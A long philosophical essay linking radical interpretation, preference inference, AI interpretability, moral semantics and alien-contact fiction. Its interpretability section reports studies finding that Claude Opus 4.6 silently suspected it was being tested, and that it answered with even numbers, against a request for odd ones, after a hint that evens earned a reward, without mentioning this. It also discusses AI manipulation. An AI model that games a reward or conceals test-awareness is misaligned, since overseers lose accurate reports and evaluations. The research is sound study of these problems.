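In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean.

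Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of what makes it true that Karl believes snow is white. Nobody could carry out the interpreter's task, and Lewis did not mean anyone to try. His answer was that Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are whatever best fits our common-sense theory of persons, which consists of platitudes such as "people tend to do what they think will get them what they want". He drew six constraints from this theory.

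| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want, in our opinion |
| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from finite and fairly simple rules |
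| Manifestation | What he is inclined to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis's principle of charity, like Davidson's, covers what a person values as well as what he believes. Lewis assumed that Karl learns from evidence roughly as we do and starts from roughly our basic values, so that we would believe and want much the same things if we had lived his life. He preferred this to a cruder version that would give Karl all our own opinions. The assumption is only approximate, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel. To the complaint that charity measures Karl by our own opinions, Lewis replied that the alternative is to use opinions we don't hold.

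Lewis was inclined to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before assigning meanings to his words, treating his speech at first as just more behaviour to explain. This order suits creatures that don't talk. But in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. We can learn about a human being from other human beings, but we would have no such help with the first visitor from another planet.

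### Trading beliefs against desires

Suppose Karl walks across town to a café that may be closed. He might be Hopeful Karl, who thinks the café is probably open and would quite like a coffee, or Doubtful Karl, who thinks it is probably closed but badly wants one. The table gives numbers for each version of Karl, with staying at home worth 0.

| | Hopeful Karl | Doubtful Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the café is open | 75% | 25% |
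| Value of a coffee | 8 | 24 |
| Cost of the walk if the café is open | 3 | 9 |
| Cost of the walk if the café is closed | 3 | 1 |
| Expected value of going | 0.75 × (8 − 3) − 0.25 × 3 = 3 | 0.25 × (24 − 9) − 0.75 × 1 = 3 |

Both Karls go. They would also make the same choice if they could see from home that the café was open, because 8 is to 3 as 24 is to 9. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is the sum of p(s) × u(s, a) over all possible states of the world *s*. We can replace the probabilities p with any others, q, that are nonzero wherever p is, and multiply each utility by p(s)/q(s). Every expected utility stays the same, so we can't tell from any choice which Karl we are watching.

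The principle of rationalisation can't help us choose between the two Karls either, since both are perfectly rational, but the principle of charity can. If Karl has found the café open on three mornings out of four, he ought to put the chance of it being open at about 75%. Doubtful Karl also dislikes the same walk nine times as much when a door at the far end is unlocked, and we know of nobody who feels that way.

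Lewis accepted that some questions about Karl may have no single answer. Quine's examples had convinced him that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of words, and he thought a compulsive thief's desires might be too confused for any interpretation to fit well. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still differ on Karl's beliefs or desires. He said that proving they could would prove "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this view a credo, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against it.

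### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who don't need to work out people's beliefs because they can predict human beings from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they don't see that he could have used a different telephone, or different words, with exactly the same effect on the market. All these possible movements would be ways of ordering 500 shares, but physics has no term for what they have in common.

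Dennett then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, and can't understand how the human did it so quickly.

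The human used what Dennett called the intentional stance. In this stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs.

Many philosophers think this makes it too easy for something to count as having beliefs. A thermostat turns on the heating as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer, and a lectern stays where it is as if it wanted to. Dennett answered that we learn nothing new about the lectern by taking the intentional stance towards it. He thought the thermostat differs from us only in degree, because its "beliefs" concern one thing and guide one action.

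Ned Block raised a harder case in the same year. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and finds each reply by looking it up. Someone using the intentional stance would predict its remarks as well as a person's, yet Block judged that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster. The machine would be too large to build, so it doesn't threaten the stance as a practical method, but it gives good reason to doubt that something has beliefs just because treating it as a believer predicts its behavior. An interpreter with Lewis's physical facts could at least find the stored conversations inside the machine.

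### The coffee drinker and her opposite

Using the intentional stance also means assuming that people are rational, and often they aren't. Someone who drinks coffee at ten at night and lies awake until three may care more about coffee than sleep, or may care more about sleep but be bad at thinking ahead. Researchers face this problem when they try to have a machine learn people's preferences by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone doesn't determine an irrational agent's preferences, even if we favor the simplest explanation.

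They describe a person, whom we can call Anna, with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, gives the action she takes in each situation. Her reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much she values it. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her good sense, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

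p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, including what Anna would do in situations that never arise, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, every reward function fits, because for any R there is some planner that turns it into π.

Suppose Anna drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening.

| Planner | Morning reward (coffee, tea) | Evening reward (coffee, tea) | What Anna drinks |
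|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | coffee, then tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | coffee, then tea |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed routine | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | coffee, then tea |

A household robot that knew Anna's policy, meaning what she would do in any situation, could predict every drink she would ever take. It still couldn't tell whether she wants coffee or drinks it against her own wishes, so it wouldn't know whether to make her a cup in the morning or hide the jar.

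Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler hypotheses, which is how scientists usually deal with absurd ones, doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can calculate π by applying p to R. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. The indifferent planner with zero reward is hardly more than a copy of π, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
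3. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair fits equally well and costs only two minus signs.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to specify all of Anna's biases, so it is probably more complicated than the indifferent one.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and the argument for it is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Anna would have to include the size of every effect like this. Favouring programs that run quickly doesn't make simplicity a sufficient guide to what she wants either.

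The anti-rational Anna may not be a real possibility. We might say that reliably getting yourself coffee in the morning is just what wanting coffee is, and that the reversed reward function is a bad name for the same preference. That seems right, and Lewis's principle of rationalisation rules her out anyway. But this doesn't solve the problem of the late-night coffee, because both explanations of it make Anna fairly rational and they differ on whether she is making a mistake.

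### Assumptions that do the work of charity

An observer who wants to know Anna's preferences therefore has to assume something about how she chooses. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. This excludes the anti-rational Anna, but it treats mistakes as random. If Anna drinks coffee late every night because she never thinks ahead, an observer using this method will conclude that she doesn't mind losing sleep.

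It helps to model the particular bias, by allowing that a person may give too little weight to the future and estimating how strong the effect is. Anna's complaints at three in the morning would also help, if we assume they are a better guide to her values than her coffee drinking. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they specify what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions, which nobody could have learned from observing behaviour alone.

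Lewis's interpreter assumes that Karl is mostly rational and wants roughly what we would want in his place. These assumptions closely resemble the principle of charity. They are probably right about other humans, because we have similar bodies and upbringings. With an alien or an AI, it is still reasonable to assume rationality, since a creature that gets difficult things done must be choosing its means well. It is much less reasonable to assume shared values. We ruled out doubtful Karl because his feelings about the walk were unlike those of anyone we know, which would be a poor reason to rule out the same feelings in a Martian.

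Another way to learn what someone wants is to look inside their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will.

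If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to work out what she believes and wants. A program that wanted money might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while a program that wanted to please Bob might estimate the chance from his behaviour and call if it was below one half. But reading the code works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that chance. Brains and the internal states of neural networks have no such labels.

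### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, set out what it would take to read beliefs and desires from a machine's internal states. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false. Believing it, wanting it to be true, and giving it a probability (a credence) are different attitudes to it. Researchers often look for the concepts that are active in a network, but Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because a system that expects a war is very different from one that is trying to start one.

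Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, in which one system records another's attitudes as they change. Part of the log for a chess program might look like this.

| Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win the game |
| Judgment (credence 0.8) | Moving my queen to f8 wins |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |

Lewis had already suggested that each entry list a person, an attitude, a degree, a time and a sentence. No log could be complete, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" and endless similar statements. Chalmers would record the attitudes that are active or important. He also thinks some entries may need new notation, because a machine could have attitudes to propositions that no human sentence expresses.

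AI researchers are much like Dennett's Martians. They can know every number in a network and calculate exactly what it will do next. Chalmers accepts that such a calculation may predict better than talk of goals, but it doesn't explain why the system acted, and it misses generalisations. To avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, he uses a broad notion of attitude under which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Dennett's critics thought a notion this broad made it too easy for something to count as having beliefs. The breadth suits Chalmers's purpose because it lets an engineer worry about a machine's goals without first deciding whether it is conscious.

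To fill in a thought log, we need to know what a given internal state represents. Philosophers' theories mostly appeal to what the state correlates with in the world (information) or what it makes the system do (use). Chalmers finds that existing methods each supply part of what the log needs.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell from a network's internal states whether a proposition is true. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, and their probes could tell from its internal state which squares held black discs. When the researchers altered that state to represent a black disc as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the state contains information about the board and that the network uses it. But a researcher has to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true, which is easy for a disc on a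 board and much harder for a goal that nobody knows the system has.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and represents each of a model's internal states as a combination of a few of them. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had 34 million features. Just under half seemed interpretable, and one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionary lists concepts but doesn't show what the model believes about the bridge or wants to do with it.

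A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, is already in sentences and sometimes mentions goals. But it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer, and it probably leaves out a lot.

Externalism adds another difficulty. If the word "water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth, nobody can tell which liquid a machine is thinking about by examining only its internals. Chalmers suggests that a log could include facts about the machine's surroundings or use a phrase like "the clear liquid around here".

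### Putting internal states into words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe the internal states of other language models in ordinary English. Work in 2024 dealt with narrow tasks, such as answering questions about a model's instructions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a model on about a million examples to answer any kind of question about activations, the lists of numbers inside the original. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The trained copy named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. On another test, involving hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%.

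*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask almost the same question about a model that Lewis asked about Karl. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then reversed the options in case the oracle favoured one position.

An oracle's answer is hard to trust because the oracle may be able to guess a plausible answer from the question alone. Oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of some oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

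Natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into a short description and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They scored the result by

1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error of always guessing the average activation),

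using squared errors, so that 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than the average. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but in both, people were discussing how to design tests. When the researchers made the test questions more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. They warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean Claude assigns a 20% probability to being tested, so the method doesn't yet supply the credences that Chalmers wants in a log.

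They also tested how these states affect Claude's behavior. They asked Claude for an odd number, but a note in its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's state, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's internal state. Claude then gave odd numbers more often.

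Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right state. A library's shelf number picks out a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the training does not require a description to rule out rival accounts of the same state. Quine's linguist had the same problem with "rabbit" and "rabbit part". The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details.

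Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced Claude's choice of numbers, but point out that the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain answers. This is a fair criticism, and further experiments could address it. A belief can serve different goals, so if Claude were trying to avoid the reward, a belief that even numbers earn it should lead Claude to choose odd ones, while a mere leaning towards even numbers would not.

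If the descriptions captured a model's beliefs and desires, they should help people predict what it would do in new circumstances, as the intentional stance does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on naturally occurring behaviour. In one case, Google's model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30. They gave another AI system the original conversation and asked whether a change like this would alter the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

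The methods do better at revealing information that a model has but can't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the native language of people who wrote essays in English, and to guess when books were written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word from most of the word-guessing models by describing how their activations differed from the original model's.

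Bazzani and Mossing also tried to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their improvements to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Lewis gave his interpreter the facts about Karl's present state and about what Karl would do in other circumstances. Someone who reads only a machine's activations may have to run experiments to learn what it would do in other circumstances.

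## Moral words between minds with different values

An interpreter who has worked out what a stranger believes and wants must still decide how to translate the stranger's moral words. If the stranger seems to say that murder is good, either his values are appalling or "good" is the wrong translation. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the English philosopher R. M. Hare described a case where "good" seems to be the right translation.

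### The missionary and the cannibals

A missionary arrives on a distant island and finds that the cannibals use the word "good", as he does, to praise people and their actions. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while they apply it to people who are "bold and burly" and take more scalps than average. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the story's stereotype of native peoples, but they retell it because so many later arguments about moral language have the same form.

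According to Hare, the cannibals would know that the missionary was praising people and would be surprised only by which people he praised. Hare then supposed that the meaning of "good" depended on what speakers apply it to. The missionary's word would mean something like "does no murder", and the cannibals' word something like "collects many scalps". When the missionary said that scalp-hunters were not good, he would only mean that they commit murder, which no cannibal would deny. But we still see a disagreement, because the missionary is against the next raid and the cannibals are for it.

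Hare concluded that the main function of "good" is to commend, and that moral disagreements are conflicts between commands rather than beliefs. This is a version of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are not beliefs about how things are.

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should choose translations that make most of what speakers say true. This seems to favour translating the cannibals' word as "takes many scalps" rather than "good". We prefer "good" because they use the word to praise people and decide what to do. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* describes a case without this similarity to our use of "good". If people on another world called an action "right" only when it involved a lot of cardiovascular activity, and said that doing "obligatory" things burns fat, we would conclude that they were talking about exercise.

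### Moral Twin Earth

Hare's argument works only if people who apply a word to very different things can't be using it to refer to the same property. In 1988 the philosopher Richard Boyd denied this. He was defending naturalist moral realism, the view that natural facts make some moral claims true, whatever anyone thinks. Boyd held that "good" refers to the property that causally regulates our use of the word, and that we can be badly wrong about this property. Newtonian physicists, for example, were talking about mass even though they were wrong about space and time. So the missionary and the cannibals could both be talking about goodness, with at least one side mistaken.

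In *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992) and several related papers, Horgan and Timmons replied with a moral version of Putnam's Twin Earth, the planet where "water" refers to a different liquid. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" to think about well-being and to decide what to do, just as we do. But suppose we call an act good when it produces the most happiness overall, while they call it good when they could will everyone to act on the same principle. If killing one innocent person would save many others, we might call the killing good when they would not. The argument, which Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* sets beside Putnam's, runs roughly as follows.

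1. If "good" gets its reference as "water" does, it refers on each planet to whatever property regulates its use there.
2. Different properties regulate its use on the two planets.
3. So if "good" gets its reference as "water" does, it refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. But when we call the killing good and they deny it, they are denying what we said, so "good" refers to the same property on both planets.
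5. So "good" does not get its reference as "water" does.

The fourth step relies on a judgment about the case. Two people arguing about whether a glass of XYZ is "water" can stop arguing once they learn that their words refer to different liquids, but learning what regulates each planet's use of "good" would not settle whether to kill the innocent person.

### Replies from moral realists

Väyrynen defends Boyd by pointing to a condition in his theory that critics often overlook. For "good" to refer to a property, the property must affect how people use the word, and that influence must also tend to make what they say about goodness more accurate over time. If people on both planets keep reasoning about morality without bias and their views converge, as many people's views about slavery and the divine right of kings have done, Boyd's theory implies that they were talking about the same property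 all along.

If their views never converge, at most one planet is approaching the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that the planets must then differ in how they use the word "good", in the beliefs they started from, or in how they reason. Once we specify that difference, he says, it is no longer clear that "good" refers to the same property on both planets. This part of the defence is less convincing, because two communities that would argue for ever about killing the innocent person still seem to be arguing about the same thing.

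Other philosophers accept that the words may differ in meaning and explain the conflict another way. Plunkett and Sundell think that many moral disputes are really about how we should use a word. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. Two councillors who know everything about electric bicycles might still argue about whether they are "bicycles", because the answer determines who may use the cycle path. The two planets could likewise be arguing about which acts should be called "good". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that the planets may also mean different things by "should", and then the same problem arises when they argue about how "good" should be used.

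Elliott and Isserow argue that people can disagree even when their words differ in meaning. Suppose a visitor says it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". A woman from Earth objects. She has misunderstood him, but they still disagree, because she thinks it is wrong to torture any conscious being, including those that can speak. In the same way, if we call giving to charity "obligatory" and people on Moral Twin Earth deny it, we probably also disagree about whether there are weighty reasons to give.

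This is a good reason not to infer that people mean the same thing just because they seem to disagree. The argument works best if both sides mean the same by "reason", but if "good" can vary between planets, it's not obvious why "reason" can't. Even if it did vary, some conflict would remain, because the two sides would still want to do incompatible things.

### The pebble-sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an imaginary species cares most about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They eat, mate and work only so that they can sort pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but readers can work it out from the species' history.

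| Pebbles in the heap | Equal rows of two or more | The pebble-sorters' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | correct |
| 8 | 2 rows of 4 | incorrect |
| 9 | 3 rows of 3 | incorrect |
| 23 | none | correct |
| 91 | 7 rows of 13 | correct for centuries, now incorrect |
| 103 | none | correct |
| 1,957 | 19 rows of 103 | two countries went to war over it, now incorrect |

The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, which can't be split into smaller equal heaps of more than one pebble. A philosopher ended the war over a heap of 1,957 pebbles by displaying a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Everyone found this persuasive, though nobody in the story says that 19 × 103 = 1,957.

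The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence. A few relativists among them warn that it might prefer heaps of 8. Most find this absurd, because they think a mind stupid enough to consider 8 correct would be no threat. They believe that even if an AI had been built long ago to make heaps of 91, it would eventually have seen its mistake and rewritten its own goals. They reason that smarter minds make better heaps, since better-educated societies have always done so and fish make no heaps at all.

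In *Sorting pebbles into correct heaps*, Yudkowsky mocks people who expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to adopt human ethics. An AI built to make heaps of 91 would soon discover that 91 is 7 × 13, but that would give it no reason to stop, since its goal was never to make prime heaps. As one commenter observes, we can tell that a heap of 8 is incorrect without devoting our lives to prime heaps. Likewise, a brilliant pebble-sorter could learn exactly which acts humans call cruel, but it would not try to prevent them unless it also cared about cruelty.

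Another commenter, more hopeful, argues that people who build an AI that can communicate with them will give it a morality similar to their own without even trying. If the pebble-sorters told such an AI to make "correct" heaps, he says, it would see that they meant primes, even if they didn't know this themselves, and would never make a heap of 8. But an AI could understand what we mean by "cruel" well enough to talk to us about cruelty without minding cruelty at all.

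The pebble-sorters' word for "correct" would be hard for Quine's linguist to translate. If she translates it as "prime", nearly everything they say about heaps today is true, but she can't explain why they fought a nuclear war over a number. Translating it as "good" explains the war but makes their moral views sound mad. She needs both translations to predict which heaps they will build and understand how much they care. Under the "prime" translation, we have no factual disagreement with them about the heap of 91, but we would still have a serious conflict if they wanted to grind up our cities for pebbles.

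### Finding moral facts and following them

A moral realist can reply that ethics differs from sorting pebbles because moral facts give every rational being a reason to act. On this view, a sufficiently able reasoner would discover these facts, as it would discover facts of physics, and would act on them.

The first half of this reply has some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Derek Parfit's view that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so we can reasonably hope that they will come to agree. Self-interest, prejudice and mistakes about non-moral facts also explain part of the present disagreement. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* adds that philosophy needs no laboratory, and that an AI could probably imitate whatever lets humans know philosophical truths.

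The pebble-sorters also came to agree, however, and what they agreed on was true, since nobody's opinion can make 91 prime. So their story is compatible with there being moral facts that an AI could discover. But it casts doubt on the second half of the reply, that whoever knows the facts will follow them. Many people knowingly act wrongly, and calling them irrational wouldn't stop them. Yudkowsky had already argued that no argument would convince every possible mind, and getting a mind to act on a conclusion takes more than convincing it.

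### Whether anything settles which moral concepts to use

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund raises a problem that remains even if moral facts exist and every able reasoner follows the ones it knows. Another community might have a concept, which he writes as "ought*", that settles what its members do just as "ought" settles what we do, but that applies to different actions.

McPherson's review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* introduces the problem through a character called Bad Guy, who uses "ought*" where we use "ought". We tell him, truly, that he ought not to have done something, and he replies, just as truly, that he did what he ought* to have done. We say that he had a reason to go by "ought" instead, and he answers that he had a reason* to go by "ought*". Neither of us has to say anything false as long as we each keep to our own terms, which McPherson calls an "alarming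 symmetry".

The symmetry threatens what Eklund calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting. It does not threaten a realist who claims only that there are objective facts about what we ought to do, since there can also be objective facts about what we ought* to do. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) considers how an ardent realist might answer.

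One answer is that "ought*" is impossible because any concept that guides action the way "ought" does must refer to the same property. If that were true, "good" would probably refer to the same property on Earth and Moral Twin Earth too. But it is hard to see how a word's role in guiding action could determine which property it refers to. Even if it does, another community might live by concepts whose roles all differ from that of "ought" just enough that this answer doesn't apply.

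Another answer is that our concepts are privileged in some way. If "privileged" means "the ones we ought to use", Bad Guy can say that his are the ones we ought* to use. If it means something purely descriptive, such as that they pick out more natural groupings, we can still ask why that should decide how anyone lives, since prime numbers are a very natural grouping and few of us would base our lives on them.

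Eklund suspects there may be no further fact to find. Some philosophers say that once we know what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, we only have to decide what to do, and that a decision can't be true or false. McPherson, who has some sympathy for ardent realism, complains that Eklund dismisses the appeal to special moral properties in a single paragraph.

Eklund's problem makes it harder to rely on moral truth to make other minds behave well, because a mind could reason perfectly and know every moral fact but act on other truths instead. It doesn't give us a reason to behave like Bad Guy, since our own judgments about what we ought to do are still true.

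### Machines that extend human concepts

People could try to teach a machine their own moral concepts instead of hoping that it will discover them. Suppose the pebble-sorters train one on every heap of up to 200 pebbles. It might learn that a heap is correct if it can't be divided into several equal rows of two or more pebbles. Or it might learn to check only rows of 2 to 16. The two rules agree about every heap smaller than 289, which is 17 × 17, so the training heaps fit both. But a heap of 1,957 is correct only under the second rule. A machine that had learned that rule would start to build heaps of that size, which the pebble-sorters once fought a war over.

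Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that philosophers often have to work out how a concept such as knowledge, which we apply confidently to familiar cases, applies to strange ones. They revise their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. AIs will have to extend concepts such as honesty and harm to situations that no human has faced, and Carlsmith wants them to do so in ways that humans would endorse on reflection.

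He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no correct answer. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, for example, may depend on how we choose to extend our moral concepts. We might still want a machine to extend them our way simply because it is ours, even if we can't describe it. If so, teaching a machine ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

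Small differences between an AI's values and ours often won't matter. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman version of honesty, and extends it by "schmilosophy", its counterpart to philosophy. This AI could still be honest whenever honesty matters. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a case where the details could matter enormously. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, but we have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A very capable AI will know how people would respond to almost anything it might say. It can't always ask us what is acceptable, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. It may also know that our answer depends on how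 it phrases the question, so even its choice of phrasing could be manipulative.

Carlsmith divides the challenge in two. He expects that advanced AIs will eventually be able to do human-like philosophy, because a superintelligence would understand better than humans do how humans extend their concepts. The harder part is getting an AI to reason that way when it could reason in some other way, just as Yudkowsky's AI could identify prime heaps and still build heaps of 91. Carlsmith regards this as mostly the same problem as getting AIs to do other research that is hard to check, but he sees two reasons it could be worse. The first is that an AI may pick up good scientific reasoning from many kinds of training but may not pick up habits of thought that are peculiar to humans. The second is that no experiment shows that an ethical conclusion was wrong.

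He still thinks researchers can make progress now by training AIs on good examples of such reasoning, improving how people judge it, and studying how AIs reflect on their values. He would leave many of the subtlest questions until trustworthy AIs can help. Questions about manipulation need answers before then, because those AIs will already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, is less optimistic and doubts that human judgments of philosophy would remain reliable once a superhuman AI was optimising for them. He also points out that humans disagree so much about philosophy that many of them must be wrong. He finds it unacceptable either to impose one tradition on everyone or to have AIs somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions. Carlsmith takes no position on whose philosophy an AI should follow, and compares the question to asking whose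 wishes it should serve. A single machine could apply "good" as both Hare's missionary and his hosts would on reflection only if reflection brought their views much closer together.

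## Contact with aliens in fiction

Hare described his missionary in a page or two, but a novelist may have to portray an alien for hundreds of pages, and so has to settle questions that a philosopher can skip, such as how the alien sends a message and why. The magazine editor John W. Campbell challenged science fiction writers to invent a creature that thinks as well as a man, but not like one. Reactor's *Embracing the Impossible Puzzle of Stanislaw Lem's Solaris* quotes the challenge and raises the question of whether a human could truly understand such a creature.

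We can read stories about contact with aliens as arguments. The writer assumes some facts about an alien, works out what happens when people meet it, and expects the reader to draw a conclusion about communication. A reader who dislikes the conclusion can look for an assumption to reject.

Many authors avoid the problem of how humans and aliens could communicate. *A philosophy of first contact* (Simons 2021) lists the usual ways: the aliens speak English, people shoot them before anyone tries to talk, a gifted human reads their minds, or both sides start from mathematics and the rest follows easily. In Camille Flammarion's *La fin du monde* (1894), Martians send a message telling people to leave Italy because a comet is about to hit the Vatican. The characters argue about whether Martians would know Italy by name, but they hardly doubt that Martians can write to them.

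### Lem's failures of contact

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought all these solutions relied on a "myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that people are ready to understand whatever they meet. In *Solaris* (1961), a single living ocean covers most of a planet, and scientists have studied it for over a century. The ocean alters the instruments they lower into it, and no experiment gives the same result twice.

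The scientists in *Solaris* have filled a library with theories and names for the ocean's enormous formations, such as "mimoids" and "symmetriads". Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode (2021), in *Revisiting Solaris*, point out that this amounts to little. The narrator, a psychologist called Kelvin, says that about three hundred forms occur fairly regularly, but also that the ocean rarely repeats itself. He says that a mimoid looks like a city from high up, but attributes the resemblance to "the need for any sort of analogy with something familiar".

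The ocean then produces living copies of people from the scientists' memories, including Kelvin's dead lover, Harey. These visitors might be a gift, an experiment or a side effect, and nobody can find out which. Lem later wrote that the ocean was certainly active but should not be called either "thinking" or "non-thinking". So after a century the scientists still don't know whether anything the ocean does comes from a mind, which is the first question about any signal.

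In *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists study a repeating pattern of neutrinos from space. They make a strange substance by following part of it, but they never learn what the pattern means, or even whether it is a message. The narrator, a mathematician called Hogarth, compares the scientists to a savage who warms himself by burning books and thinks he has benefited greatly from them.

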